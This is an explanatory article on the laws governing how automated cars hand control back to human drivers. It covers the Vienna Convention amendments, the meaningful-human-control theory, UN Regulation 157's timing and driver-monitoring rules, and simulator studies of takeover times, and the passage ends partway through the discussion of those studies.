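# Legal requirements for transition demands and human intervention in automated systems

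## Handover requests, stop powers and what counts as real control

Many automated systems operate on the condition that a person can take over from them or stop them. Road vehicles usually use a transition demand, which is a request from the automated system for the human to take over the driving. The handover is the transfer of control from that demand until the human is driving safely. Other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, make no such request, and the law may instead require that a person be able to disregard or stop them. Since 2017, lawmakers in Germany, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations have written both arrangements into binding rules. Some of these rules give the person a real chance to change what the machine does, but others may create only a formal intervention point, a moment when the law entitles or obliges a person to act, whether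 or not they could act effectively.

### A handover on the motorway

A driver is reading a book on a motorway while the car steers, brakes and monitors the traffic. The automated system needs clearly visible lane lines. On one short stretch the paint has worn away, so the car uses its digital map and follows the vehicle ahead. The lines later disappear for a longer stretch, and the car prompts the driver to take the wheel. Except for the book, this example comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation.

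While reading, the driver had left the dynamic driving task to the car. This task consists of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment. The driver still chooses the destination and route, which are not part of that task. The need for lane lines is part of the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

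SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must still watch for hazards and supervise the system constantly, which rules out reading.

The car in the example is at Level 3. At this level, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task within its operational design domain, but it depends on a fallback user, the person in the vehicle expected to take over when the system issues a transition demand.

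A Level 4 system also handles its own failures and departures from its domain, if necessary by bringing the car to a stable stop. It may still prompt someone to drive, but safety does not depend on whether they respond. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, makes the same distinction between systems that require you to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" and those that require it only for you to reach your destination.

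The levels describe features, not whole cars. One car may offer a Level 2 feature on ordinary roads and a Level 3 feature in motorway traffic jams, so a person's role can change several times in one trip.

At Level 3, the fallback user need not monitor the road but must be receptive. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. The fallback user must be receptive to more than the car's own alerts. If a tyre bursts, for example, they should feel the car pull to one side and take over even if no transition demand comes. After a demand, a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds", but the standard does not define "several". If nobody responds, some Level 3 systems can pull onto a clear hard shoulder, but the level does not guarantee a safe stop, and the vehicle may halt in its lane.

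The SAE standard describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". It defines each role by what the person is supposed to do under the system's design, so a driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver in SAE's terms. Legislators who adopt these categories therefore also assume that people do what they are supposed to do, and the standard offers no evidence for this.

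### Rules on products, conduct and liability

Three bodies of rules can apply to the same handover. Product rules govern how the manufacturer builds the car, including what form the demand takes, how long the car goes on driving, and whether a hand on the wheel overrides the system. Authorities usually check these features before sale through type approval, which confirms that a vehicle model meets the technical rules. UN Regulation 157, for example, generally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after an unanswered demand before it starts to stop by itself. Conduct rules cover what the driver must do, including whether they may read while the system is driving and how quickly they must respond. Liability rules determine who pays or faces punishment when someone gets hurt.

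If a car gives a driver who is reading ten seconds to take over and the driver needs fifteen, the manufacturer has complied with the product rule, but the driver may well have broken a conduct rule. This doesn't determine who bears the loss, because a legislature can place it on the driver, the manufacturer or an insurer.

Forms of liability also differ in how much control they require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms, such as strict liability, need only a fairly simple causal link between a person and an event. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A statute that names a responsible human without ensuring that the person meets those conditions may be unfair, they argue, and hard for prosecutors to enforce.

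### From a driver in control to a driver "deemed" present

Lawmakers came to require an override largely because an older treaty, the *Convention on Road Traffic* (Vienna, 1968), required a driver. The treaty obliges its member states to keep their rules of the road in line with its chapter on driving and their technical rules for vehicles in line with an annex. A member state that wants to permit self-driving cars must therefore make them comply with the treaty or get the treaty changed.

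Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and its fifth paragraph requires the driver to be able to control the vehicle "at all times". Article 13(1) adds that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can perform every manoeuvre required of them. Another paragraph of Article 8, as worded before the automation amendments, requires drivers to minimise any activity other than driving.

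Those articles are hard to apply to a car that steers itself, because it is unclear whether a person who isn't steering is controlling the car. Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General circulated in September 2014 and which took effect in 2016. *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, contains the English text. Under the new paragraph 5bis of Article 8, a system that influences driving satisfies the control requirements if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles or, failing that, if the driver can override it or switch it off. An override is a human input that takes priority while the system is still active, whereas switching the system off, or deactivation, leaves the human with the whole driving task.

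The amendment has a limited scope. The treaty requires an override only for systems outside the UN regulations, so for other systems the details of human intervention depend on those regulations. The override clause also concerns the machine's capability, so a system that switches off when the driver taps the brake meets the clause even if the driver is reading a novel and unaware that anything is wrong. Paragraph 5bis refers only to the two provisions on control and leaves unchanged the requirements to have a driver and to minimise other activities.

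An override helps a driver who is watching and disagrees with what the car is doing, but it does little for one who is looking elsewhere. A system that lets the driver look away but cannot guarantee a safe stop on its own therefore needs a transition demand to get the driver's attention back in time to take over.

Article 34 bis, proposed by Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland, goes further. Under the wording in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2021), the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with domestic and international technical rules for vehicles and with domestic legislation on operation. The amendment would stand unless, within a year, more than a third of the member states rejected it or asked for a conference. The UK government (2021) said it was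 part of the consensus in favour. The article entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

The sponsors explained their reasoning in a memorandum attached to the *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts these negotiations. They separated law on vehicle design from law on vehicle operation and required compliance with both. They limited their proposal's effect to the territory of the state whose rules apply, so that no state has to admit driverless cars because a neighbour does. They also excluded the systems covered by paragraph 5bis, which still need an actual driver.

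Article 34 bis contains no override condition. It does not require a person on board or a means for anyone to stop the vehicle, although a state may add either requirement through its own legislation on operation. For vehicles that rely on the article, the treaty largely leaves human intervention to national law and the technical regulations.

### Tracking and tracing

An override is a weak test of control. In its typology, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists three key requirements for a "human on the loop", where the system drives and a person may intervene: a safety driver in the vehicle, a manual override usable at any time, and a valid driving licence. An inspector could confirm all three in a parked car without learning whether the safety driver would notice a problem at motorway speed.

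"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt at a more demanding standard. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force, though nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They first argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may be able to act and still lack the information or the options to influence events. Their example, quoted from Horowitz and Scharre, is a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". A badly designed transition demand would put the person who receives it in much the same position.

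Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Their adaptation extends the process to include machines and results in two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The system's behaviour must change in the right way if those reasons or facts change, so good results so far are not enough. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later applied the condition to cars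 that switch between human and automated driving. According to the summary in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), the car's behaviour should match people's reasons at several levels, from obeying traffic law and getting home to overtaking and steering. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should make one that the driver would call smooth.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

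A system can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. A car on a motorway might, with rare exceptions, handle closed lanes, signals and emergency vehicles as both its driver and the traffic authority would want. Tracking requires sufficient responsiveness, not perfection, so the car may well pass. Its engineers know about the exceptions but assume that the driver is responsible for using the car. The driver accepts that responsibility but believes there are no exceptions. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the car's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who deploy it.

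The reverse also happens. A test driver knows that a prototype follows only painted lines, accepts responsibility for it, and takes it into roadworks where the old lines lead to a barrier. Tracing holds, but the car follows the lines regardless of what anyone wants. A working override could fix this if the driver sees the barrier and has time to steer, because the theory counts the human operator as part of the system that has to respond to reasons.

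Scholars disagree over whether anyone needs to be able to intervene at the last moment. In the weapons debate, some insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda holds that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance, but object that a procedure does not by itself give a commander a sound understanding of the weapon. Article 34 bis rests on a similar assumption, since prior compliance with technical and operating rules takes the place of the driver, and a similar objection applies to it.

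The theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track, which is partly a political choice, and it is also hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had yet specified general system properties for putting them into practice across different settings. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) still found a lack of methods for directly evaluating whether drivers and automated cars interact in a way that supports such control. It combines behavioural measurements with questionnaires in a simulator study of drivers overtaking on a two-way road.

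### Five questions to put to a rule

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to compare directly with the text of a regulation. Five plainer questions cover much of what they require of the person who is supposed to intervene.

1. **Does the person get notice?** Nobody can act on a reason they do not know about. A transition demand is one form of notice and the lurch of a burst tyre is another. An automated decision that is wrong but looks normal gives none.
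2. **Do they have enough time?** Opportunity is one of the usual conditions of criminal responsibility, and it shrinks with speed. The relevant time runs until the person can drive safely or judge soundly, which may be well after they first touch the controls.
3. **Do they understand the situation?** This is the tracing condition applied to the person on the spot. They need to know what the system can and cannot do, and what is happening now. Without that, a prompt response may be no more than the reflex at the light.
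4. **Do they have means that work?** The system has to respond to the person's input, and the input has to lead somewhere safe. A stop button, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions as one means of intervention, is of limited use if stopping is itself dangerous or if the harm is already done.
5. **What happens if they do nothing?** The car may stop safely, stop in a live lane or carry on. The law may meanwhile blame the person, the manufacturer or nobody.

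These questions are a working test, not a legal standard. A system may fail several of them and still be lawful. It may also be safe, since a Level 4 car that always stops well by itself protects a sleeping passenger who has no control. Answering "no" to the first four doesn't prove that humans have lost all control, because under the tracing condition an engineer or an operator elsewhere may hold it. But those answers do count against a rule that still treats the person in the seat as the one in charge.

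## UN Regulation 157: how an automated car hands control back

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways for long periods without driver input. These systems fit SAE Level 3, but the regulation goes beyond that level by requiring the car to bring itself to a halt, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, if the driver does not respond to a transition demand.

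The current version, the 01 series of amendments, took effect on 4 January 2023 and allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. Its consolidated text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), gives many requirements in seconds and metres, so one can calculate how much time and distance a driver gets. It does not set rules on whether the driver may read or watch a film while the system is driving.

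### Switching the system on

The system is off each time the driver starts the car. It may become active only after a deliberate action by the driver, and only if all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safety or functioning.
- The system has passed its self-check.
- The data recorder is working.
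- The weather and the road are within the system's limits.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical separation between the two directions of traffic.

If any of these conditions is no longer met during the journey, the car must generally issue a transition demand immediately. Unbuckling the seat belt can therefore trigger a demand, as can driving into fog too thick for the sensors.

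The requirement for a separated road keeps the system away from most crossing pedestrians and oncoming cars, which would leave a driver who is looking elsewhere very little time to react. The car must still avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h if the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. Above 60 km/h, the car need only have strategies to reduce the chance of a collision.

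### When the transition demand comes

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation to the approval authority. The timing depends on whether the system knows about the event in advance.

A planned event is one known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. The system must issue the transition demand early enough to give the driver time to respond and, if the driver does not, to stop the car before the exit.

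An unplanned event is one that the system has no advance information about, although its designers should expect such events. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event or any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation. The worn lane lines in SAE's motorway example would count as an unplanned event unless the car's map already showed them.

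A general clause also requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, but gives no figure. For a planned event, the manufacturer can provide more time by having the system issue the demand earlier. For a fallen load, the demand can't begin until the sensors detect the load, so the time available depends on how far away it is at that point. The regulation therefore leaves the system responsible for avoiding a collision, and requires it to "manage all situations including failures" for as long as it is active, including during a demand.

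### The first ten seconds

A transition demand begins with a visual signal and at least one other signal, which may be a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. An indicator near the driver's line of sight, which is steady during normal operation, must also change, for example by flashing or switching colour.

The demand must escalate within 4 seconds of starting and stay escalated until it ends. Once escalated, it must include a haptic warning, one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The haptic warning matters because a driver wearing headphones and looking at their lap could miss both a light and a chime.

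The car must also suspend any film, game or other non-driving activity on its built-in displays as soon as the demand begins. This removes a reason to delay, and the interruption itself alerts the driver. The rule covers only built-in displays, so it does not apply to a phone or to the book in the earlier example.

During the transition demand, the system keeps driving. It may slow the car but may not stop it unless the situation requires it, such as when something is blocking the lane. There is a minor exception for haptic warnings that begin below 20 km/h. The driver can therefore put down a book and look around before taking the wheel.

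If the driver doesn't respond, paragraph 5.4.4.1 requires the car to begin the minimum risk manoeuvre, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The paragraph sets this minimum wait but no maximum, so a car that kept driving for 20 or 30 seconds with its warnings running would not breach it.

Other provisions do restrict the manufacturer. The car must stop before a planned event, it must not cause foreseeable and preventable collisions, and the approval authority audits the whole design. But no paragraph sets a deadline for starting the stop if the driver has fainted on a clear road with no exit coming up.

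The minimum wait protects drivers who are slow but able to take over. If cars could stop after three seconds, many of these drivers would be stationary on a motorway just as they reached for the wheel. A maximum would mainly protect other road users, by limiting how long a car may keep driving with nobody able to take over. The regulation leaves the maximum to the manufacturer's design and the authority's judgement.

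The ten-second minimum does not apply to severe failures. If an essential component such as an electronic control unit fails, or if the car loses its power supply, brakes or tyre pressure, the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin at once. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

### How the car stops

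During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², or about 40% of the acceleration of gravity. It may brake harder very briefly, for instance to jolt the driver to attention, or if there is a severe failure. The hazard lights come on at the start. The picture of the hands must become more urgent, for example by flashing red.

The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which may allow it to reach the hard shoulder. It should normally wait three seconds before starting a lane change, and should avoid making a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², so the regulation allows slightly more disturbance to other traffic to get the car out of the way.

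Even a car that can change lanes may stop in a live lane, with its hazard lights on, if the hard shoulder is full or a failure rules out a lane change. The regulation's list of possible stopping areas includes the slowest lane and the car's own lane.

Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car may not move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they have restarted the car. The paragraph on minimum risk manoeuvres doesn't require the car to call for help, which matters if the driver is ill.

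### How far the car travels

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, or 361 metres during the ten-second wait. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 163 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 36.1² ÷ 8). The table gives the same figures for 60 km/h, along with the minimum distance at which the regulation requires the sensors to recognise a target ahead.

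| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Minimum forward sensor range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time taken to cover the sensor range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

A car travelling at 130 km/h must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned event, assuming it holds its speed and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough. The car can do this easily because its map shows where the exit is.

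If an obstacle first appears at the edge of the minimum sensor range, a car travelling at 130 km/h would reach it in about four seconds. The transition demand has to escalate at around that time, and the minimum wait ends six seconds later. Braking at the gentle rate of a minimum risk manoeuvre would not stop the car in time either, because it needs 163 metres and only 150 are available.

The required sensor ranges are based on braking at 5 m/s². At that rate a car needs 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, which leaves about 20 metres of that range, or roughly half a second, for the system to react. A person who is reading could not take over in that time, so the system itself has to deal with sudden obstacles.

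The regulation requires the car to perform a separate emergency manoeuvre when braking at less than 5 m/s² would no longer prevent a collision. The car may brake as hard as it can, swerve, or do both, without input from the driver. The system continues driving after the emergency.

The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how short these events are. Suppose another car pulls into the lane while travelling 36 km/h (10 m/s) more slowly. The regulation divides the difference in speed by twice 6 m/s², the assumed braking rate, and adds 0.35 seconds for delay:

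10 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds

The automated car must avoid the collision if more time than this is left before impact when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line. The factor of two accounts for the gap closing more and more slowly as the automated car brakes. The duty applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

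For other situations, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". An annex offers two models of such a driver as guidance. In one, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. This driver is already watching the road, but the person in an ALKS car may not be. The ten-second wait helps that person only if the car can keep driving safely in the meantime.

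### Checking that the driver is available

A transition demand works only if someone is there to respond, so the car must monitor the driver whenever the system is on. It first checks that the driver is present, and it must issue a transition demand if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or has unbuckled the belt. If the driver leaves the seat at 130 km/h and does not return, the car will travel at least 397 metres before it begins to stop, counting one second for detection and ten for the demand.

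The car must also check driver availability, meaning whether the person in the seat could respond. The regulation's suggested criteria include blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements and use of controls that only the driver can reach. At least two of the chosen criteria must each have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the system must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a distinctive warning. It must do the same if it can monitor fewer than two criteria, for example because sunglasses are hiding the driver's eyes from the camera.

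If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without an appropriate reaction, the car must issue a transition demand. The time limits can add up. Suppose a driver loses consciousness immediately after meeting both criteria, in a car that uses the full permitted intervals:

- 30 seconds may pass before the system considers the driver unavailable.
- 15 more seconds may pass before the warning turns into a transition demand.
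- At least 10 more seconds must pass before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins.

The total is 55 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 2 kilometres. It can be longer, because the last ten seconds are a minimum.

Manufacturers may choose a shorter interval, and the system may classify the driver as unavailable at any time, so a camera that detects closed eyes could trigger the warning much sooner. The car keeps driving itself during those 55 seconds, and if it meets roadworks it must issue a transition demand immediately instead of finishing the countdown. The risk is that the car will need a human driver at some point in that minute and none will be available.

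Availability is a modest standard even when the monitoring works well. A driver absorbed in a novel passes the check by blinking and turning the pages. The check shows that the driver could probably respond, but it doesn't measure how long they would need to understand the traffic around them.

### What counts as taking over

At the handover, the car separately checks whether the driver is attentive. The driver passes if the system confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, that they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer may use other criteria if they are equally safe, and must document how the system confirms the criteria used.

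A driver can answer a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel while passing this test, and the system then switches off. Holding the wheel is not enough for this method if the driver is still looking at a phone.

Other ways of taking over are less demanding. A driver who is holding the wheel can switch the system off without passing any attentiveness test, either by braking harder than the system or, where the manufacturer allows this, by overriding it with the accelerator. Someone who wakes suddenly, grabs the wheel and brakes hard may therefore receive full control before having looked at the road. A driver can also take over by turning the wheel with enough force for long enough. The required force and duration must vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other things, which lets a manufacturer make it harder for a distracted driver to take over by accident.

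This is reasonable because a driver who has seen a danger that the sensors missed shouldn't have to wait for a camera to confirm their attentiveness before the brakes respond. But it means that only some handovers require the driver to be attentive. Even then, the check measures the direction of the driver's gaze or head, not what they have understood, so a glance at a mirror is enough even if the driver hasn't noticed a motorcycle in it.

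If a driver who isn't holding the wheel brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes priority, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This overrides the system without deactivating it, so a tap on the brake doesn't leave the car with nobody steering. Switching on the indicator also triggers a transition demand.

After deactivation, the car must not switch automatically to a lower level of assistance that continues to steer or control the speed. Otherwise, a driver who has just taken over might think they had full control while the car was still doing part of the driving. The car may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver readjust to steering, and emergency functions such as automatic braking stay on.

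The approval tests check that the demands appear, escalate and lead to a stop as described. They do not require a minimum share of drivers to take over successfully within ten seconds. The audit rules list testing with real users only as one example of how a manufacturer might validate its design. The regulation therefore provides no evidence that ten seconds is enough, and driving experiments are needed to answer that question.

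### Where the car may limit the driver

The regulation's introduction promises that the driver can override the system "at any time". The detailed paragraphs are more qualified.

The system's off switch must resist accidental use, for example by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system is switched off, so that the car is not left without anyone steering. Putting the switch on the steering wheel is one way to do this. There is some doubt about whether the switch works during a transition demand, because paragraph 5.4.4.1 treats it as a valid response but paragraph 6.2.5.2, read literally, does not list it.

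During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay deactivation until the risk of an imminent collision has passed. The regulation gives no reason for this, but the likely one is that hard braking startles people. A driver who grabs the wheel in alarm could cancel the braking needed to avoid a crash, and would then have perhaps a second to resume it.

The system may also reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision, such as when a driver reaching for a bag on the back seat pulls the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane. Manufacturers may adopt other arrangements for severe failures, as long as they declare them and a testing body assesses whether they allow a safe transition.

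All of these limits make sense for a driver who has not been watching, but they are harder to justify when the driver judges the situation more accurately than the sensors do. If the system falsely detects a car in the next lane, it could suppress a swerve the driver needs to avoid a real obstacle. The regulation then gives priority to the system's assessment, and the driver has no separate way to override it.

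The Vienna Convention's override condition applies only to systems outside the UN regulations, so an ALKS car can comply with the treaty even though it may sometimes not act on the driver's input.

In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed correcting "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to *UN R157* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The change would fit the text better, since the power to suppress inputs applies to overrides. The promise would still not be entirely accurate, because the system may delay deactivation too.

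### What the data recorder can show

After a crash, investigators will want to know whether the person or the system was driving. Every ALKS car must therefore carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which logs the interactions between the two. It makes an entry when any of the following happens, among other events:

- The driver activates or deactivates the system.
- The system issues a transition demand.
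- The system reduces or suppresses a driver's input.
- An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends.
- A minimum risk manoeuvre begins.
- A severe failure occurs.
- The car detects a collision.

Each entry in the recorder includes the date, the time and, where relevant, the reason. The reason for a transition demand can be a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or a driver who has pressed a pedal or used the indicator. The software version running at the time must also be identifiable.

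A record might show an unplanned transition demand at 14:03:10, a minimum risk manoeuvre at 14:03:20 and a collision at 14:03:26. This would show that the system was still active, that it had issued a demand, and that the driver had not switched the system off before the manoeuvre began. It would be strong evidence against a manufacturer's claim that the driver was already in control, and would also count against a driver's claim that there had been no demand.

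The recorder's clock records whole seconds and only has to be accurate to within one second. If the errors in two entries ran in opposite directions, an interval recorded as ten seconds could really have been about eight or twelve. A car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in one second. When several entries share the same time, the recorder must preserve their order. Investigators can therefore tell that a driver deactivated the system before a collision, but perhaps not whether this happened a tenth of a second or most of a second earlier, which could determine whether the driver had any chance to avoid it.

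The recording requirements also have gaps. The recorder doesn't have to log when the demand escalated, the warning before an unavailability demand, the result of the attentiveness test, where the driver was looking, or when they first touched the wheel. The listed reasons for deactivation are the off switch and overrides by steering, braking or accelerating. The list has no separate entry for a driver who responds to a demand by taking the wheel and looking at the road, even though the regulation treats this as a proper response. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum.

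A compliant record can therefore show that a handover failed without showing why. The driver in the example may have been asleep, or may have looked up immediately and spent ten seconds trying to make sense of the roadworks, and the record would contain the same three entries in either case. The record is useful evidence of whether the car gave notice and what happened when nobody took over, but it provides little evidence of whether the driver understood the situation.

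The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port. Investigators can combine it with data from the event data recorder, a separate device that stores information about the crash. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, although according to a footnote the drafters were considering 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. National and regional law determines who may see the data.

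### From 60 to 130 km/h

According to the United Nations treaty database, the regulation dates from 24 June 2020, took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as primarily a traffic jam assistant.

Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the original text took effect. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) records that experts from Austria, China, France, the United Kingdom and several other delegations were "rather supportive" and offered technical comments. Germany proposed rules for automated lane changes at the same time.

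The two proposals were linked because stopping in lane is much more dangerous when surrounding traffic is moving at motorway speed. The drafting history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) shows that a special working group was still settling the lane-change requirements for systems above 60 km/h in spring 2022. WP.29, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, adopted the 01 series that June. The final text requires manufacturers that want a higher speed to provide a longer sensor range and the ability to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

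The minimum waiting period is ten seconds at both 60 and 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car travels more than twice as far while it waits and needs nearly five times the distance to stop. The higher limit is therefore much more demanding for the system, while the driver gets the same guaranteed time to make sense of much faster traffic.

Both versions remain in use. Until 1 September 2027, countries that apply the regulation must accept approvals first issued under the original text before 1 September 2023.

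Later amendments have mostly dealt with other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarizes four supplements to the 01 series, all adopted by WP.29 between 2023 and 2025. They clarify how the recorder logs aborted lane changes, update the rules on electromagnetic interference, revise the wording on restarting the car, and limit regular lane changes to roads where the system can handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind.

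GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the forum's members adopted UN Regulation 185, a general regulation on automated driving systems, in June 2026, along with 92 amendments to fit existing regulations to it. A fifth supplement, listed for a vote at the same session in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt from Regulation 157 any lane keeping system already approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers could then choose between Regulation 157's fixed times and the new regulation's safety case.

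The British proposal of May 2026 is part of a planned sixth supplement. It would also require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority, which would have 14 days to upload the information to a database shared with other authorities. Authorities could eventually use the database to find patterns of failed handovers that no single car's recorder can show. A seventh supplement, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists for a vote in March 2027, concerns manufacturers' safety management and systems that operate in several countries. None of these summaries mentions any change to the four-second escalation, the ten-second minimum or the intervals for monitoring the driver.

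## Takeover experiments: how much time drivers need

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly drivers can resume driving after automation. In a typical one, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, receives a transition demand, and then steers, brakes or presses a button. The time between the demand and that first input, called the takeover time, usually averages two to five seconds, well within the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows before the car may start to stop. But drivers may make that first input before they know what is happening around the car, and the average does not show how long the slowest drivers take.

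### When to stop the clock

A handover has several stages, so the measured time depends on which stage ends the measurement. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several stages in the same drivers for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. In August 2015 they tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. One group played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 120 km/h. Other groups read newspaper articles, monitored the automated car or drove manually throughout. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the Tetris players to reach each stage.

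| Stage | What it indicates | Time for 90% of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | The driver has responded to the demand | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | The driver is able to steer and brake | 6–7 s |
| System switched off | The driver has the whole driving task | 7–8 s |
| First looks at the mirror and speedometer | The driver has begun to check the traffic and their own speed | 12–15 s |

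Kuehn and colleagues concluded that a takeover period must exceed eight seconds for at least 90% of drivers to react correctly. A ten-second period meets that condition. By eight seconds, 90% of drivers had switched the system off, but it took at least 12 seconds for 90% to have checked a mirror and the speedometer, so some drivers must have switched the system off before looking in a mirror.

A mirror glance is an imperfect measure of awareness. Manual drivers in the same situations reached the stages up to five seconds sooner, but they did not look in the mirror immediately either, so automation explains only part of the 12 to 15 seconds. The comparison understates the difference in awareness, since a manual driver already has some idea of what is behind the car.

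Drivers take even longer to regain stable steering. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds of manual driving, then many more, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds.

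That result means that a driver may steer unsteadily for more than half a minute after a handover has formally ended. At the simulated speed limit of 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. The result doesn't mean that a transition demand should last 40 seconds, because the experiment measured time from when the automation switched off. Drivers generally did better when the automation switched off on a regular schedule, which suggests that a planned event, such as a motorway exit, is easier for them than an unexpected one.

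### Short warnings and unhurried handovers

*Take over!*, a 2013 paper by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, examined what happens when drivers have very little time to take over. In a BMW simulator, company employees worked on a tablet task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved, revealing an accident in the lane, and the car issued a transition demand. Of the 28 drivers analysed, 15 received the demand five seconds before the car would reach the accident, and 13 received it seven seconds before. A comparison group drove manually and met the same accident with no warning tone.

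With five seconds' warning, drivers first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3. With seven seconds, those averages rose to 3.1 and 3.7. Drivers in both groups seemed to respond quickly, but many drove badly. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. Some drivers with the shorter warning made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the next lane was free.

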